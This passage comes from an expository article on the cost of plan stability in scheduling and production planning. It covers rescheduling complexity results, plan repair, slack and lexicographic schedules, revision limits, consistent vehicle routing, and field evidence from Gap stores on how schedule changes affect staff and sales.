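The first move saves 15, the second 6 and the third only 1. Stopping at two moves means accepting a loss of 2.9%, but the planner has to choose the right two jobs. Moving the three-hour and five-hour jobs gives 35, while moving the two longest, which seems natural, gives 36.

Baram and Tamir found an efficient way to reach the lowest possible sum of finishing times with the least costly set of moves. They match each job to a position on a machine and weight the finishing times so heavily that moving costs only break ties. The large charge in the three-worker example set the opposite priority, putting the number of changes first and the cost second.

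Limiting the total cost of the moves is harder. Finding the best schedule is easy without such a limit, but Iwanir and Tamir (2018) proved in *Analysis and Experimental Study of Heuristics for Job Scheduling Reoptimization Problems* that it is NP-complete with the limit, even if the only change is one extra machine.

Their proof uses jobs whose moving cost equals their length, with a budget of half their total length. It adds many longer jobs that each cost more to move than the whole budget. These wait at the end of the queue on the old machine, so each hour of work left ahead of them delays them all. The best schedule therefore moves as much work as the budget allows. It can use the whole budget only if some group of the shorter jobs adds up to exactly half their total length, and determining whether such a group exists is a well-known NP-complete problem. This difficulty depends on moves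 having different costs. Baram and Tamir have an efficient algorithm for the case where every move costs the same and jobs can move only to new machines.

Fitting new orders into an existing schedule shows a similar divide. In *Rescheduling for New Orders*, Hall and Potts (2004) studied versions of the problem that limit disruption and versions that penalize it in the schedule's score. For almost every combination of score and disruption measure, they either found an efficient algorithm or proved that one is unlikely to exist.

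As described earlier, minimizing the sum of finishing times is easy with a limit on the largest shift and NP-hard with a limit on the total shift. Rener and colleagues report the same result for minimizing the largest delay beyond a due date. With a limit on the largest shift, the old jobs can keep their order, so the planner only has to sort the new jobs and fit them in. With a limit on the total, shifting one old job leaves less room to shift the others. Both problems are also NP-hard when each old job has its own limit, as Zhao and colleagues showed in 2016. A factory that promises every customer the same maximum delay therefore has a much easier problem than one that negotiates individual limits.

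The difficulty of rescheduling also depends on how the new jobs are scored. *Rescheduling on a single machine with part-type dependent setup times and deadlines* considers a machine that needs different setups for different parts and must still meet the old jobs' deadlines. The problem is easy if the goal is to finish the last new job as early as possible, but NP-hard if the goal is to minimize a weighted sum of the new jobs' finishing times.

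These results describe the most difficult cases, and real repairs can be much easier. Auckland's repairs took seconds because each search covered a small part of the timetable. In the log-truck study, finding the most stable plan was faster than finding the cheapest one within a given limit. Hardness is therefore a reason to time an exact method on real data before relying on it, and to have a faster approximate method ready in case it is too slow.

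### Repairing a plan or starting again

In *Plan stability* (2006), Fox, Gerevini and colleagues tested whether repair is better than planning from scratch in automated planning, where software chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A plan may fail because the situation differs from what the planner expected or because the goal changes. They compared a planner that started again with one that adapted the old plan using a repair method built on the planning system LPG.

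*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared (2025)* reports that repair kept more of the old plan than starting again did, and could also produce the new plan faster. In the worst case, however, adapting a plan can take as long as starting again.

The advantage in stability is less surprising, because a planner that starts from scratch isn't designed to favor the old actions. The test doesn't show that repair is more stable than re-optimization with a change penalty, which also takes the old plan into account. Brown and colleagues used that kind of re-optimization for the Coast Guard.

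Repairing a plan can change more of it than necessary. In 2022, *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* introduced the first automated planning method that guarantees a new plan as close as possible to the old one. The method translates the repair into an ordinary planning problem that existing planning software can solve.

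## Making a first plan that needs fewer revisions

In the match-up example, the machine could rejoin its schedule only because the schedule already contained two idle hours. Planners can add such slack deliberately. They can also choose a first plan that is easier to repair, or one that works in several possible futures.

### Spare time and spare stock

Leus and Herroelen worked out where idle time does the most good on a single machine. In their example, six one-hour jobs have to fit into a nine-hour shift, which leaves three spare hours. Each hour of delay costs 4 for jobs 5 and 6 and 1 for the others. One job will overrun. It is most likely to be job 3, which has a 30% chance and would take two extra hours. These are the expected delay costs for two orders of the jobs, with any spare time in the best places:

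| Order of jobs | No spare time | Three spare hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 5, 4, 1, 3 | 4.080 | 1.435 |
| 5, 2, 1, 3, 6, 4 | 8.455 | 1.005 |

Without spare time, the first order is the best possible. It runs the jobs from lowest to highest by their chance of overrunning times their average overrun, divided by their delay cost. Job 3 has the highest value, so it goes last, where it can't delay any other job.

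With three spare hours, the second order is best. Job 5 goes first, so no other job can delay it, and one spare hour follows it. The other two spare hours follow job 3 and fully absorb its overrun before the important job 6 begins. Without gaps, this order costs twice as much as the other, so a planner who adds gaps to a finished schedule may miss the best arrangement.

The method assumes that exactly one job overruns. Leus and Herroelen also simulated eight-job schedules in which up to four jobs overran, and the method's schedules still had much lower delay costs than those from simpler rules. But their model fixes the length of the shift, so the delay costs leave out whatever else the machine could have produced in the idle hours, which make up a third of the shift in the example.

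Safety stock protects production quantities in a similar way. One way to size it is to use a chance constraint, a rule that the plan must satisfy with at least a stated probability. Suppose weekly demand averages 100 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and the factory wants a 95% chance of meeting it. If demand follows a normal distribution, the factory needs about 116 units. If demand is then 110, the factory can use the extra stock and leave this week's production unchanged, although it has to replace the stock later.

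Weijers and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Lin and Uzsoy in which chance constraints made plans more stable by building up safety stock. In a 2018 study by Ziarnetzky and colleagues, combining chance constraints with regularly updated forecasts improved performance as long as the factory had some spare capacity. Without spare capacity, a factory cannot easily replace the safety stock it uses.

### Choosing a tied plan that is easy to repair

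Some protection against disruption doesn't require a worse plan, because equally good plans can differ greatly in how well they survive one. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (Letsios and Misener, 2019) studies this for jobs that can run on any of several identical machines, where the goal is to minimize the makespan, or latest finishing time.

Suppose there are four machines, one 12-hour job and twelve one-hour jobs. Because of the long job, no schedule can finish before hour 12. A schedule that puts all the short jobs on one other machine finishes at hour 12, so it is optimal even though two machines stand idle.

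A lexicographically optimal schedule first minimizes the latest finishing time, then the second latest, then the third, and so on. Here it puts four short jobs on each of the other three machines. The makespan is the same, but the difference matters if the customer cancels the long job and the factory keeps every other job on its assigned machine:

| First schedule | Finishing times before | Makespan after the cancellation |
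|---|---|---|
| All short jobs on one machine | 12, 12, 0, 0 | 12 |
| Lexicographically optimal | 12, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Best possible for the new situation | – | 3 |

The accepted loss is 33% with the lexicographic schedule and 300% with the other one.

Letsios and Misener proved a general version of this result. Their repair method keeps every assignment that is still possible. It then goes through the jobs without a machine, such as new jobs or those from a broken machine, from longest to shortest and assigns each to the machine with the least work. If the first schedule is lexicographically optimal, the makespan after a single disturbance is at most twice the best possible. The disturbance can be a new or cancelled job, a job that becomes longer or shorter, or the loss or addition of a machine. If the first schedule is an arbitrary optimal one, the ratio of the repaired makespan to the best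 possible can grow in proportion to the number of machines.

The guarantee weakens when there are several disruptions. With ten machines, two cancelled jobs and no other changes, the bound rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4. These are worst cases, so Letsios and Misener also ran simulations, randomly disturbing about a fifth of the jobs and machines and repairing at least 50 different starting schedules for each problem. Starting schedules closer to the lexicographic optimum tended to produce better repaired schedules.

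A lexicographic schedule does not worsen the original objective, but it takes more computation to find. Within a 1,000-second limit, the researchers' own algorithm found the lexicographic optimum and proved it optimal in over 60% of the moderate test problems and over 30% of the hard ones.

### Planning for several demand scenarios

Much of the instability in production plans comes from fitting the plan too closely to one forecast, and a method that optimizes less can avoid some of it. According to Weijers and colleagues, Ponsignon and Mönch (2014) compared a rule-based procedure for assigning production with a genetic algorithm, which searches for low-cost plans by repeatedly combining and altering earlier ones. The rule-based plans were more stable but cost more.

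Another option is to keep optimizing but to include several forecasts. A two-stage stochastic program separates the decisions the factory must make now from those it can make after it learns the demand. If x stands for the first group, the program minimizes

F(x) + Σ p(s) · Q(x, s),

where F(x) is the immediate cost, p(s) is the probability of scenario s, and Q(x, s) is the lowest cost of completing the plan if that scenario occurs.

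In the five-period example, suppose demand in period 5 will be 45, 60 or 75 units, with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. The average is 60, so a model that uses only the average raises the first order from 100 to 150 units. Given the costs calculated earlier for each outcome, the average cost is 450 for an order of 150 and 448 for an order of 100. The two-stage program therefore leaves the order at 100, and small changes in the average forecast no longer cause large changes in it.

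Weijers and colleagues tested this approach at NXP, with data on high-demand products from a single product family. They compared a linear program that used one demand scenario with a two-stage program that used five equally likely scenarios. One of the five was the linear program's scenario, and they drew the other four from distributions they had fitted to past demand.

They then simulated 26 weeks of production, re-optimizing the plan every week, and repeated the simulation ten times. Each week, some products' demand changed, usually by less than 10%. These were the results:

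| Measure | Two-stage program compared with the linear program |
|---|---|
| Stability, giving near weeks more weight | Higher on average, and steadier from week to week |
| On-time delivery | Slightly higher, but not significantly |
| Inventory | Slightly lower; the 95% confidence intervals were separate in 60% of weeks |
| Time to calculate a plan | About 0.75 seconds instead of 0.5 |

The linear program's plans became much less stable in weeks when demand changed for many products. Its inventory also grew during the simulation, while the two-stage program's leveled off. Weijers (2025), in *Improving Plan Stability in Semiconductor Master Planning Through Stochastic Optimization and Simulation*, attributes the instability and higher inventory to the linear program's tendency to overreact to demand changes.

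The two-stage program had no penalty for changing the plan, so the extra stability was a by-product of preparing for several outcomes. Delivery and inventory were at least as good, so there was no sign of a loss in exchange for that stability. However, the study doesn't report total costs, so any such loss can't be calculated as a percentage.

The evidence is still limited. There were only ten runs, and the simulation left out products whose sales were starting up or running down, as well as uncertainty in supply. The researchers didn't test other numbers of scenarios or other probabilities. Their published formulation also gives each scenario its own production quantities, but it doesn't show how these become the single plan that the factory follows. If the method averages them, part of the stability could come from the averaging.

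### Steadier forecasts

A firm can also try to keep its forecasts from changing sharply. Forecasters usually update their prediction for a given week as that week approaches, and the later versions are more accurate on average. But two forecasters can be equally accurate at every stage and still differ greatly in how much they revise their predictions.

*Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* illustrates this with a seller of a perishable product who can order at three times before the selling period. Adding units later costs more, and so does cancelling them. Suppose average demand is 20 and the first forecast is too high. The two forecasters then predict these averages:

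| Forecaster | First forecast | Second forecast | Third forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 24 | 22 | 21 |
| Jumpy | 24 | 18 | 21 |

Both forecasters are off by 4, then 2, then 1. The steady one approaches the right answer from one side, while the jumpy one alternates between too high and too low. A seller who follows the jumpy forecasts may cancel units in the second round and buy them back at a higher price in the third.

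The researchers simulated 10,000 selling periods, at two selling prices and with three ways of ordering. This is how much more profit the seller made with the steady forecasts:

| Ordering method | Selling price of 10 | Selling price of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for the most profitable quantity each time | 0.83% | 2.12% |
| Use the median forecast twice, then aim for the most profitable quantity | 1.24% | 3.49% |
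| Wait and order once, after the last forecast | 0% | 0% |

Jumps in the early forecasts do not affect a seller who waits, because that seller never acts on them. But in this example, waiting was less profitable than planning early, even with an unstable plan. The seller who waited made 7% less profit at the higher price and 18% less at the lower one than a seller who used the first method with the jumpy forecasts.

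To produce steadier forecasts, the researchers train a neural network for accuracy and add a penalty for differences between successive forecasts of the same period, much like a change penalty on a production plan. The network predicts a range of possible demand, and users can choose which part of the range to stabilize. A warehouse that sets its safety stock by the highest likely demand might stabilize only the upper end. In tests on two data sets, the method made forecasts more stable without a substantial loss of accuracy.

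The seller's gains come from an example in which the researchers made the two forecasters equally accurate, so steadiness didn't reduce accuracy. With real data, a forecaster who smooths too heavily delays useful information, and the plan reacts late to a real change in demand. Steadier forecasts also don't reduce the horizon effect, which doesn't depend on forecast revisions.

Forecasters have long smoothed their forecasts informally. The paper quotes the economist William Nordhaus, who wrote in 1987 that one forecaster smoothed his because a more accurate but jumpy forecast "would drive his customers crazy".

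### A fixed allowance of revisions

The methods so far make revisions less necessary but don't limit their number. In *Balancing adaptability and predictability*, Wang, Estes and Richard (2026) propose a plan with a fixed limit. The planner announces decisions for the whole horizon at the start and may revise them at most K times.

The limit applies only to decisions that people need to know in advance, which Wang and colleagues call strategic. For a factory, these might include which weeks to produce in. The amount it makes in each of those weeks can be operational, meaning the factory may change it freely.

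To find the best plan of this kind, the planner draws a scenario tree. Each node in the tree is a situation the firm could be in at a given time, and its branches lead to what could happen next. Every node has a plan for the current period and all later ones. A revision occurs at a node if its plan differs in any way from the previous node's plan for the same periods. This counts as one revision no matter how many decisions change.

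Here is a small tree, adapted from an abstract example by Wang and colleagues. A factory announces that it will produce in weeks 1 and 3 and stand idle in week 2. At the start of week 2, and again at the start of week 3, it learns whether demand is weak or strong:

| Demand in weeks 2 and 3 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, weak | Produce | Idle | Idle | 1, in week 3 |
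| Weak, strong | Produce | Idle | Produce | 0 |
| Strong, weak | Produce | Produce | Idle | 1, in week 2 |
| Strong, strong | Produce | Produce | Idle | 1, in week 2 |

If demand is strong in week 2, the factory brings the second run forward and cancels the run in week 3, in one revision. If demand is weak in both weeks, it waits until week 3 and then cancels the run. No scenario has more than one revision, so this policy is possible with K = 1.

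Now suppose the factory wants to produce in each of weeks 2 and 3 only if demand is strong in that week. Any plan it announces for week 2 will be wrong for either weak or strong demand, and correcting it takes one revision. The revised plan will also be wrong for week 3 in one of the two cases, so this policy requires K = 2.

An older approach fixes the dates of the revisions in advance. It could not produce the table's one-revision policy, in which the revision comes in week 2 in some scenarios and week 3 in another. Fixed dates are easier for people to prepare for, but the revisions may come too early or too late to be useful.

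Wang and colleagues tested their method on airport delays. When bad weather reduces the number of planes that can land, the US Federal Aviation Administration can hold flights on the ground at their departure airports. Waiting in the air costs more, three times as much per minute in the model. The agency prefers to revise these delays sparingly, since every revision forces airlines to rearrange their operations.

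The researchers used real flights to San Francisco, Newark and Chicago O'Hare on July 1, 2024, and simulated the weather. In each case, planners knew the order in which good and bad weather would arrive but not when it would change. One revision could alter the takeoff times of any number of flights. These are the results for 62 test cases:

| | Loss from allowing one revision instead of unlimited revisions | Saving from a flexible revision date instead of a fixed one |
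|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.35% | 6.38% |
| Median | 1.02% | 4.00% |
| Maximum | 16.4% | 19.9% |
| Cases with no difference | 19 | 6 |
| Cases of 10% or more | 4 | 15 |

In most cases, one well-timed revision was nearly as good as unlimited revisions. The average loss is more than twice the median because a few cases had large losses. Wang and colleagues define the loss as a percentage of the cost with limited revisions; as a percentage of the cost with unlimited revisions, the largest loss would be 19.6%.

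Some of the losses may also be too high because the one-revision problem was much harder to solve than the problem with unlimited revisions, and the solver stopped after 1,000 seconds. If it hadn't finished by then, the researchers used the best plan it had found, so a plan with a smaller loss may exist. They left out a 63rd case, the largest, because it didn't fit in the computer's memory.

In further tests on the four busiest hours at each airport, the loss from the limit grew as the weather became more likely to worsen. It almost disappeared when the researchers raised the airports' capacity in poor weather by 5%, because there were then fewer delays to rearrange. One revision with a flexible date almost always beat two revisions with fixed dates.

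Losses were much smaller in a second application, deciding when a semiconductor manufacturer should buy tools. Across the problem sizes tested, the average loss was at most 0.36% with one revision and 0.02% with two. Most of the benefit came from allowing the first revision, which improved the result by 1.4–2.2% over a plan with none. Each of these averages covers only five randomly generated problems.

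The loss is not guaranteed to be small. Wang and colleagues constructed lot-sizing problems in which allowing only one revision can multiply the plan's cost by any factor, however large. In these problems, the cheapest policy must respond to demand more than once, and each missed response is very costly.

A planner could penalize revisions instead of limiting them. In tests on simplified problems, penalties usually made the problems faster to solve. But low penalties allowed too many revisions, and high penalties usually produced worse plans than a limit of one revision did.

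However, the limit doesn't restrict how much each revision can change. An airport plan with K = 1 could still change every flight at once. A planner can prevent this by also bounding the deviation in each revision, but the loss could then be larger than in these tests.

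## Calculating what stability costs

The losses reported so far range from almost nothing to 300%, partly because researchers compared their plans with different benchmarks. To measure the loss from stability, a planner has to compare a stable plan with the best plan for the same situation.

### Solving the same problem twice

With C(x) for the cost of plan x and C* for the lowest possible cost, as before,

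accepted loss = (C(x) − C*) / C*.

The planner can calculate it in five steps:

1. Fix the updated data, including demand, available staff and machines, and work already done.
2. Solve the problem with no stability rule. If several plans tie, choose the one closest to the baseline plan.
3. Solve it again with the stability rule and no other difference.
4. Compare the two plans on the original objective, leaving out any change penalty.
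5. Report how many changes each plan makes and how far the solver may be from the true optimum.

A planner who breaks ties in favor of the baseline plan won't credit the stability rule with removing changes that had no benefit. Leaving out the penalty matters because it can be large enough to obscure the cost, as it was in the three-worker example.

Solvers often stop before proving that a plan is optimal. They then return the best plan found and a lower bound, which is a cost that no plan can beat. Suppose the free run finds a plan that costs 1,000, with a lower bound of 990, and the stable run finds one that costs 1,020. The lowest possible cost is between 990 and 1,000, so the accepted loss is between 2.0% and 3.0%. If the stable run has a lower bound of 1,005, a cheaper stable plan may exist. The stability rule itself might then add as little as 0.5% to the cost, and the rest of the loss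 would come from the unfinished search.

Gaps of this size are normal in large problems. *Bus Fleet Electrification Planning Through Logic-Based Benders Decomposition and Restriction Heuristics* (Legault, Cabral and Sun, 2025) reports gaps of around 1% for citywide bus fleet plans, and cites an earlier model that still had a gap of 4% after 25 hours on a problem with four bus routes. With a gap of 4%, an accepted loss of 1% means little because the plan it is measured against may itself be up to 4% from optimal.

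### How the benchmark decides the answer

The best repair in the three-worker example costs 13, but its extra cost depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Cost of benchmark | Extra cost of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan for the new situation | 12 | 8.3% |
| Original plan | 9 | 44% |

The 44% figure overstates the cost of stability because the original plan is no longer possible. Of the 4 units of extra cost, 3 come from the disruption and only 1 from moving fewer people. The log-truck figures have the same problem. An airline recovering from a storm would make the same mistake if it counted cancellations that no schedule could avoid as part of the cost of a stable schedule.

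Comparing a stable plan with a firm's existing practice can make stability look free. In *A case study of Consistent Vehicle Routing Problem with Time Windows*, Lespay and Suchan (2019) designed delivery routes for a Chilean food company, with one driver per customer. Their routes used fewer vehicles than the company's own and made more deliveries on time. But the company already assigned each customer to a fixed vehicle, so the improvement came from better planning. Calculating the cost of the one-driver rule would have required comparing their routes with equally well-optimized routes without it.

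The percentage also depends on which costs the objective includes. If every plan in the three-worker example had another 88 in fixed wages, the repair would cost 101 and the optimal plan 100. The loss would fall from 8.3% to 1% with no change in what anyone does.

With staff rosters, a percentage can instead exaggerate the loss. Suppose a nurse calls in sick, and the hospital scores its revised roster by the number of unwelcome shifts. If the best new roster has two and a more stable one has three, choosing the more stable one counts as a 50% loss, even though the wage bill may be the same. Reporting one extra unwelcome shift alongside the number of changes avoided would be clearer.

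### Losses over successive plans

Comparing plans within a single planning cycle can miss losses that build up slowly. Suppose a delivery company's optimizer adds a penalty of 10 to a plan's cost for each customer who changes driver. Every week, there is one more customer whom another driver could serve for 8 less per week, but the optimizer never makes the change because the saving is smaller than the penalty. If the best plan always costs 1,000 per week, the company's plan costs 0.8% more than the best plan in week 1 and 8% more in week 10. Over the ten weeks, the company pays 4.4% more than it had to.

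Repeating the comparison every week would reveal this growing gap, but it could still miss money already spent. If earlier stable plans left 50 surplus units in a warehouse, the free run and the stable run both start with those units, so neither total includes the cost of making them.

To capture both effects, planners can simulate the operation twice with the same sequence of demands and disruptions, once with the stability rule and once without it. Each simulation has to carry forward its own plans, stock and staff assignments. The difference in total cost is the loss over the whole period.

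Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?*, ran such paired simulations on recorded retail sales. One of their rules limited how often the software could switch between forecasting models, which stabilizes the planning method more than the plan itself. Allowing at most two switches raised costs by 2.66% on weekly Walmart data and lowered them by 0.11% on the M5 data set. Raising the limit to six eliminated the extra cost on the Walmart data. Their cost measure includes small charges for switching models and changing orders, so these percentages don't reflect changes in the original objective alone.

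They also limited how far each order could move from the previous one. The limit changed only 15 of 681 plans and had no benefit on average. A small measured loss can therefore mean that a rule rarely took effect, which is another reason to report how many changes it prevented.

A stability rule can never beat a true optimum for the same known data, but it can save money over time when forecasts are wrong, as in the five-period example.

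Averages can hide the cases that matter most. In the airport simulations, the largest loss was about seven times the average. Planners should report the median and the worst cases as well as the average. They should also report any cases where no plan satisfied the stability rule, because omitting them would understate the losses it causes.

### The same driver at the same time

Much of the evidence from transport concerns delivery companies that want each customer to see the same driver at about the same time of day. *A concise guide to existing and emerging vehicle routing problem variants* (2019) warns that the cheapest routes may be "of limited value" if they vary too much. This consistency is across the days of a week rather than between two versions of one plan, but the trade-off with cost is similar.

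*The Consistent Vehicle Routing Problem* (Groër, Golden and Wasil, 2009) compared consistent routes with routes made separately for each day, using five simulated problems with 1,000 customers and a five-day week. The consistent routes took 9.3% more travel time on average, with increases ranging from 6.5% to 11.3% across the five problems. Both sets of routes needed seven vehicles.

The loss was larger in 12 problems with 50 to 199 customers. Consistent routes took about 15% longer on average and 26% longer at worst. They also needed about a third more vehicles, an increase that travel time doesn't measure. In return, every customer kept the same driver. With the separate daily routes, even the best assignment of drivers to routes would have kept the same driver for only about half of the customers.

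Much of that 15% loss came from the solver. Kovacs, Parragh and Hartl (2014), in *A template based adaptive large neighborhood search*, found better consistent routes for the same 12 problems by repeatedly removing customers and reinserting them elsewhere. Compared with the same daily routes, the average loss falls to about 8% (range 2.5% to 13%). The program that made the daily routes usually comes within 1–2% of the best known solutions, so better daily routes would probably raise the loss to 9–10%.

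Exact solutions avoid this uncertainty, but only for small problems. Kovacs, Golden and colleagues (2015), in *The Generalized Consistent Vehicle Routing Problem*, solved ten problems with 10 to 12 customers and three delivery days. They varied the number of drivers per customer and the weight on consistent arrival times. These are averages, and the arrival difference is the largest for any customer:

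| Drivers allowed per customer | Arrival difference | Travel time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three (no real limit) | 5.49 | 124.94 | – |
| One | 3.87 | 127.88 | 2.4% |
| One | 1.97 | 130.04 | 4.1% |
| One | 0.97 | 135.44 | 8.4% |
| One | 0 | 152.70 | 22% |
| Two | 0 | 142.44 | 14% |

Keeping the same driver added little cost, as did halving the remaining difference in arrival times. Most of the cost came from eliminating the last small differences. Allowing a second driver reduced that cost considerably, but allowing a third did not reduce it further.

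Arrival times are much easier to control if vehicles can leave the depot at different times. Kovacs, Parragh and Hartl illustrate this with two customers, each one time unit from the depot and from each other. Both need a delivery on day 1, only customer 1 on day 2 and only customer 2 on day 3. If the driver always leaves at time 0, customer 2's delivery arrives at time 2 on day 1 but at time 1 on day 3. Giving each customer a separate vehicle removes the difference but raises total travel from 7 to 8. Leaving one unit later on day 3 also removes it, without adding travel.

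Their larger tests kept one driver per customer and cut the permitted difference in arrival times by 60%. When all vehicles had to leave at time 0, total travel and service time rose by an average of 125–186%, depending on how often customers needed deliveries, because the routes required many more vehicles. With flexible departures, it rose by only 0.6–1.6%. Some of the burden shifts to drivers, whose working day no longer starts at a fixed time. In later tests by Kovacs, Golden and colleagues, departure times typically varied by about half an hour or less for a ten-hour shift.

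Part of the 125–186% may also have come from the solver. Goeke, Roberti and Schneider (2019), in *Exact and heuristic solution of the consistent vehicle-routing problem*, solved exactly 128 of 144 problems with 20 to 30 customers and fixed departures. They also calculated lower bounds that kept the one-driver rule but ignored arrival times. These averaged 99% of the cost with both rules and were never below 91.3%, so the arrival-time rule added at most about 1% on average and 9.5% in the worst case. However, they took their time limits from larger problems, and shorter routes may have made those limits easier to meet.

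Another test by Kovacs, Parragh and Hartl comes closer to preserving a baseline plan. They built routes from four weeks of simulated orders for 1,000 customers, then adapted them to the fifth week. Total time was about 1.3% higher on average than with consistent routes designed for that week, but ranged from 8% lower to 7% higher across the six problems. The average number of vehicles was about 14% higher. The old routes also didn't guarantee the same driver for about 7% of the customers, which may explain some of the time saved.

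### When keeping the old plan is the objective

After a serious disruption, the original objective may no longer be the main concern. *Disruption Management with Rescheduling of Trips and Vehicle Circulations* (Fekete, Kröller and colleagues, 2011) studies blocked tracks on the Vienna subway. Its optimizer keeps as many of the original trips as possible. Total delay is secondary, because trains run so often that losing a few inconveniences passengers little. The optimizer usually finds a good plan within a minute.

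Such a plan has no accepted loss in the usual sense, because stability is part of the goal. The operator could measure how much passenger delay stability adds by solving the same disruption again to minimize that delay, then comparing the delays under both plans.

Fekete and colleagues also give an example in which no small adjustment is enough. Trains from both directions share one track, which takes five minutes to cross, and opposing trains need a one-minute safety gap. If two opposing trains arrive together, one must wait six minutes, so the operator can't run both when trains may be at most five minutes late. Allowing longer delays doesn't solve the problem if the directions alternate, because each opposing pair occupies the track for 12 minutes and a new pair arrives every five. The operator therefore has to cancel trips, turn trains early or send several through in the same direction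 before switching.

### The figures side by side

Inderfurth notes that almost all research on planning stability considers it separately from cost, and that simulation studies usually use measures specific to their own problem. The following figures show the range of results, but averaging them would be meaningless because the rules and benchmarks differ:

| Setting | Stability rule | Benchmark | Loss | Evidence |
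|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three workers | Move the fewest people | Best new plan | 8.3% | Worked example |
| Five-period factory | Keep the old production periods | Best new plan | 2.2% | Worked example |
| Six jobs and a new machine | Move two jobs, not three | Best new plan | 2.9% | Worked example |
| Three old jobs and a new one | Keep the old jobs as published | Best new plan | 36% | Worked example |
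| Four machines, long job cancelled | Keep every job on its machine | Best new plan | 33% or 300%, depending on the first schedule | Worked example |
| Airport delays | One revision | Unlimited revisions | 2.35% on average, 16.4% at most | Simulated weather, real flights |
| Semiconductor tools | One revision | Unlimited revisions | At most 0.36% on average | Simulated |
| Textile factory | Weight of 0.5 to 0.8 on stability | Weight of 0.1 | 0.5–10% | Simulated |
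| Factories in five industries | Weight on stability | Cheapest of six methods | 0.4–2.0%; up to 23.7% with another model of demand | Simulated |
| Ethiopian truck factory | Frozen interval of one to seven months | Other intervals in that range | No significant difference in profit | Simulated |
| Perishable product | Order once, after the last forecast | Order early and revise, with jumpy forecasts | 7–18% less profit | Simulated |
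| Retail orders | At most two switches of forecasting model | No limit | −0.11% and +2.66% | Simulated, recorded sales |
| Deliveries, 1,000 customers | Same driver, similar time | Separate daily routes | 9.3% on average | Simulated |
| Deliveries, 50–199 customers | Same driver, similar time | Separate daily routes | 15% on average; 8% with a better solver | Simulated |
| Deliveries, 10–12 customers | Same driver; same driver and time | No limit on drivers, almost no weight on time | 2.4%; 22% | Simulated |
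| Deliveries, 50–199 customers | Arrival differences cut by 60% | Same driver, no time limit | 125–186% with fixed departures; 0.6–1.6% with flexible ones | Simulated |
| Deliveries, 1,000 customers | Adapt the previous four weeks' routes | Consistent routes for the new week | 1.3% on average | Simulated |
| Log trucks | Cheapest plan on the menu | Same week before the disruption | 3.35%, including unavoidable costs | Simulated disruptions, company plans |
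| Coast Guard cutters | Favor published assignments | Original schedule | No extra transit time | Real revision, solved again |

None of these organizations carried out both the stable plan and the free one, so every comparison depends on a model of at least one of the two plans. The Coast Guard case began with a real revision, but its benchmark is the original schedule, so it doesn't show a loss that the Coast Guard accepted for stability either.

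### Why losses are often small

A small change in costs can greatly change the best plan without making the old one much worse. Suppose every cost rises or falls by at most a fraction e, while the constraints stay the same. Let b be the baseline plan, which was optimal at the old costs, and x* the best plan at the new ones. Then

C_new(b) ≤ (1 + e) · C_old(b) ≤ (1 + e) · C_old(x*) ≤ (1 + e)/(1 − e) · C_new(x*).

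The middle step holds because no plan was cheaper than b at the old costs. Keeping the baseline plan therefore loses at most 2e/(1 − e). If no cost changes by more than 1%, the loss can't exceed about 2%, however different the new optimum is. In the example with two production lines, the limit is about 0.4%, and the actual loss from keeping everything on line A is 0.1%.

There are also often many near-optimal plans. Suppose a plan consists of 50 independent choices, and taking the second-best option in any of them adds 0.1% to the lowest cost. More than 13 billion plans are then within 1% of the lowest cost. If new data make the baseline plan second-best in up to ten choices, it is still within 1% of the new lowest cost. If it becomes second-best in more than ten, the planner can change only the choices that save the most.

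This reasoning applies only while the baseline plan is still workable. When a disruption makes it unworkable, the loss depends heavily on spare capacity. Suppose the three workers have a colleague who can cover shift 1 at a cost of 6. That colleague can replace A while B and C keep their shifts, for a total cost of 12. No other plan costs less, so the accepted loss falls from 8.3% to zero. A little extra capacity had a similar effect in the airport simulations.

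Large shocks weaken the guarantee even if the old plan still works. If costs can change by 10%, the limit on the loss rises from 2% to 22%. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the planner can't know that without solving the problem again.

A poor baseline plan adds its own inefficiency. If it was already 10% more expensive than the best plan at the old costs, keeping it after a 1% change in costs can lead to a loss of up to 12%. The Chilean food company would have preserved this kind of inefficiency if it had kept its existing routes. Even a baseline plan that was optimal at first can be a poor starting point after a disruption, as in the four-machine example.

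## Whether stable plans are carried out better

An accepted loss compares two plans as if people would carry out both exactly as written. In practice, a revised plan has to reach everyone it affects, and some of them will misread it, ignore it or be unable to comply. Suppose each change causes an average of k in costs that the model leaves out, and N(x) is the number of changes in plan x. The stable plan x_s is then cheaper in practice than the optimal plan x* if

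C(x_s) − C(x*) < k · (N(x*) − N(x_s)).

In the five-period example, keeping the old production periods adds 10 to the planned cost but avoids two setup changes. It is cheaper overall if each change would cost more than 5 in confusion, overtime or waste. Firms rarely measure this cost, k, but field studies give some idea of how large it can be.

### Costs that models leave out

Many of the best descriptions come from interviews with store managers at the US clothing chain Gap. Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018) interviewed them every two weeks during an experiment in 28 stores, reported in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*. One manager explained that when headquarters changed a promotion, staff had about 30 minutes before opening to replace every sign in the store, with no extra staff hours. Putting clothes back on the shelves had to wait, so staff might tell customers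 that an item was out of stock when it was only in the wrong place.

Changes also waste preparation. One store expected a delivery of 250 boxes and received 11. Another spent 70 hours getting ready for a visit by company leaders that never happened. If managers have already called in staff for such an event, the store pays for the original plan as well as the correction.

Staff who work the same shifts need less briefing. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* quotes a manager whose Tuesday employee already knew which signs to put up for the regular Tuesday promotion. Handovers are easier too. A manager who went away for two weeks told Williams and colleagues that the staff in charge built on the regular schedule.

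Managers also recalled spending less time making the schedule once shifts were more regular. In one medium-sized store, it took an hour and a half instead of three to four hours, and in a large store, it took four hours instead of three days. Gap's headquarters didn't track this time, so no optimizer could have included it.

Unstable schedules also cause problems for workers. In a 2016 survey of US hourly workers that Williams and colleagues cite, 40% knew their schedule no more than a week ahead, and 28% no more than three days ahead. About half of Gap's part-time staff had a second job, so a late change at Gap could clash with their other job. Equitable Growth's *Retail workers' unpredictable schedules affect sleep quality* (2019) links unpredictable schedules at Gap to workers' sleep quality.

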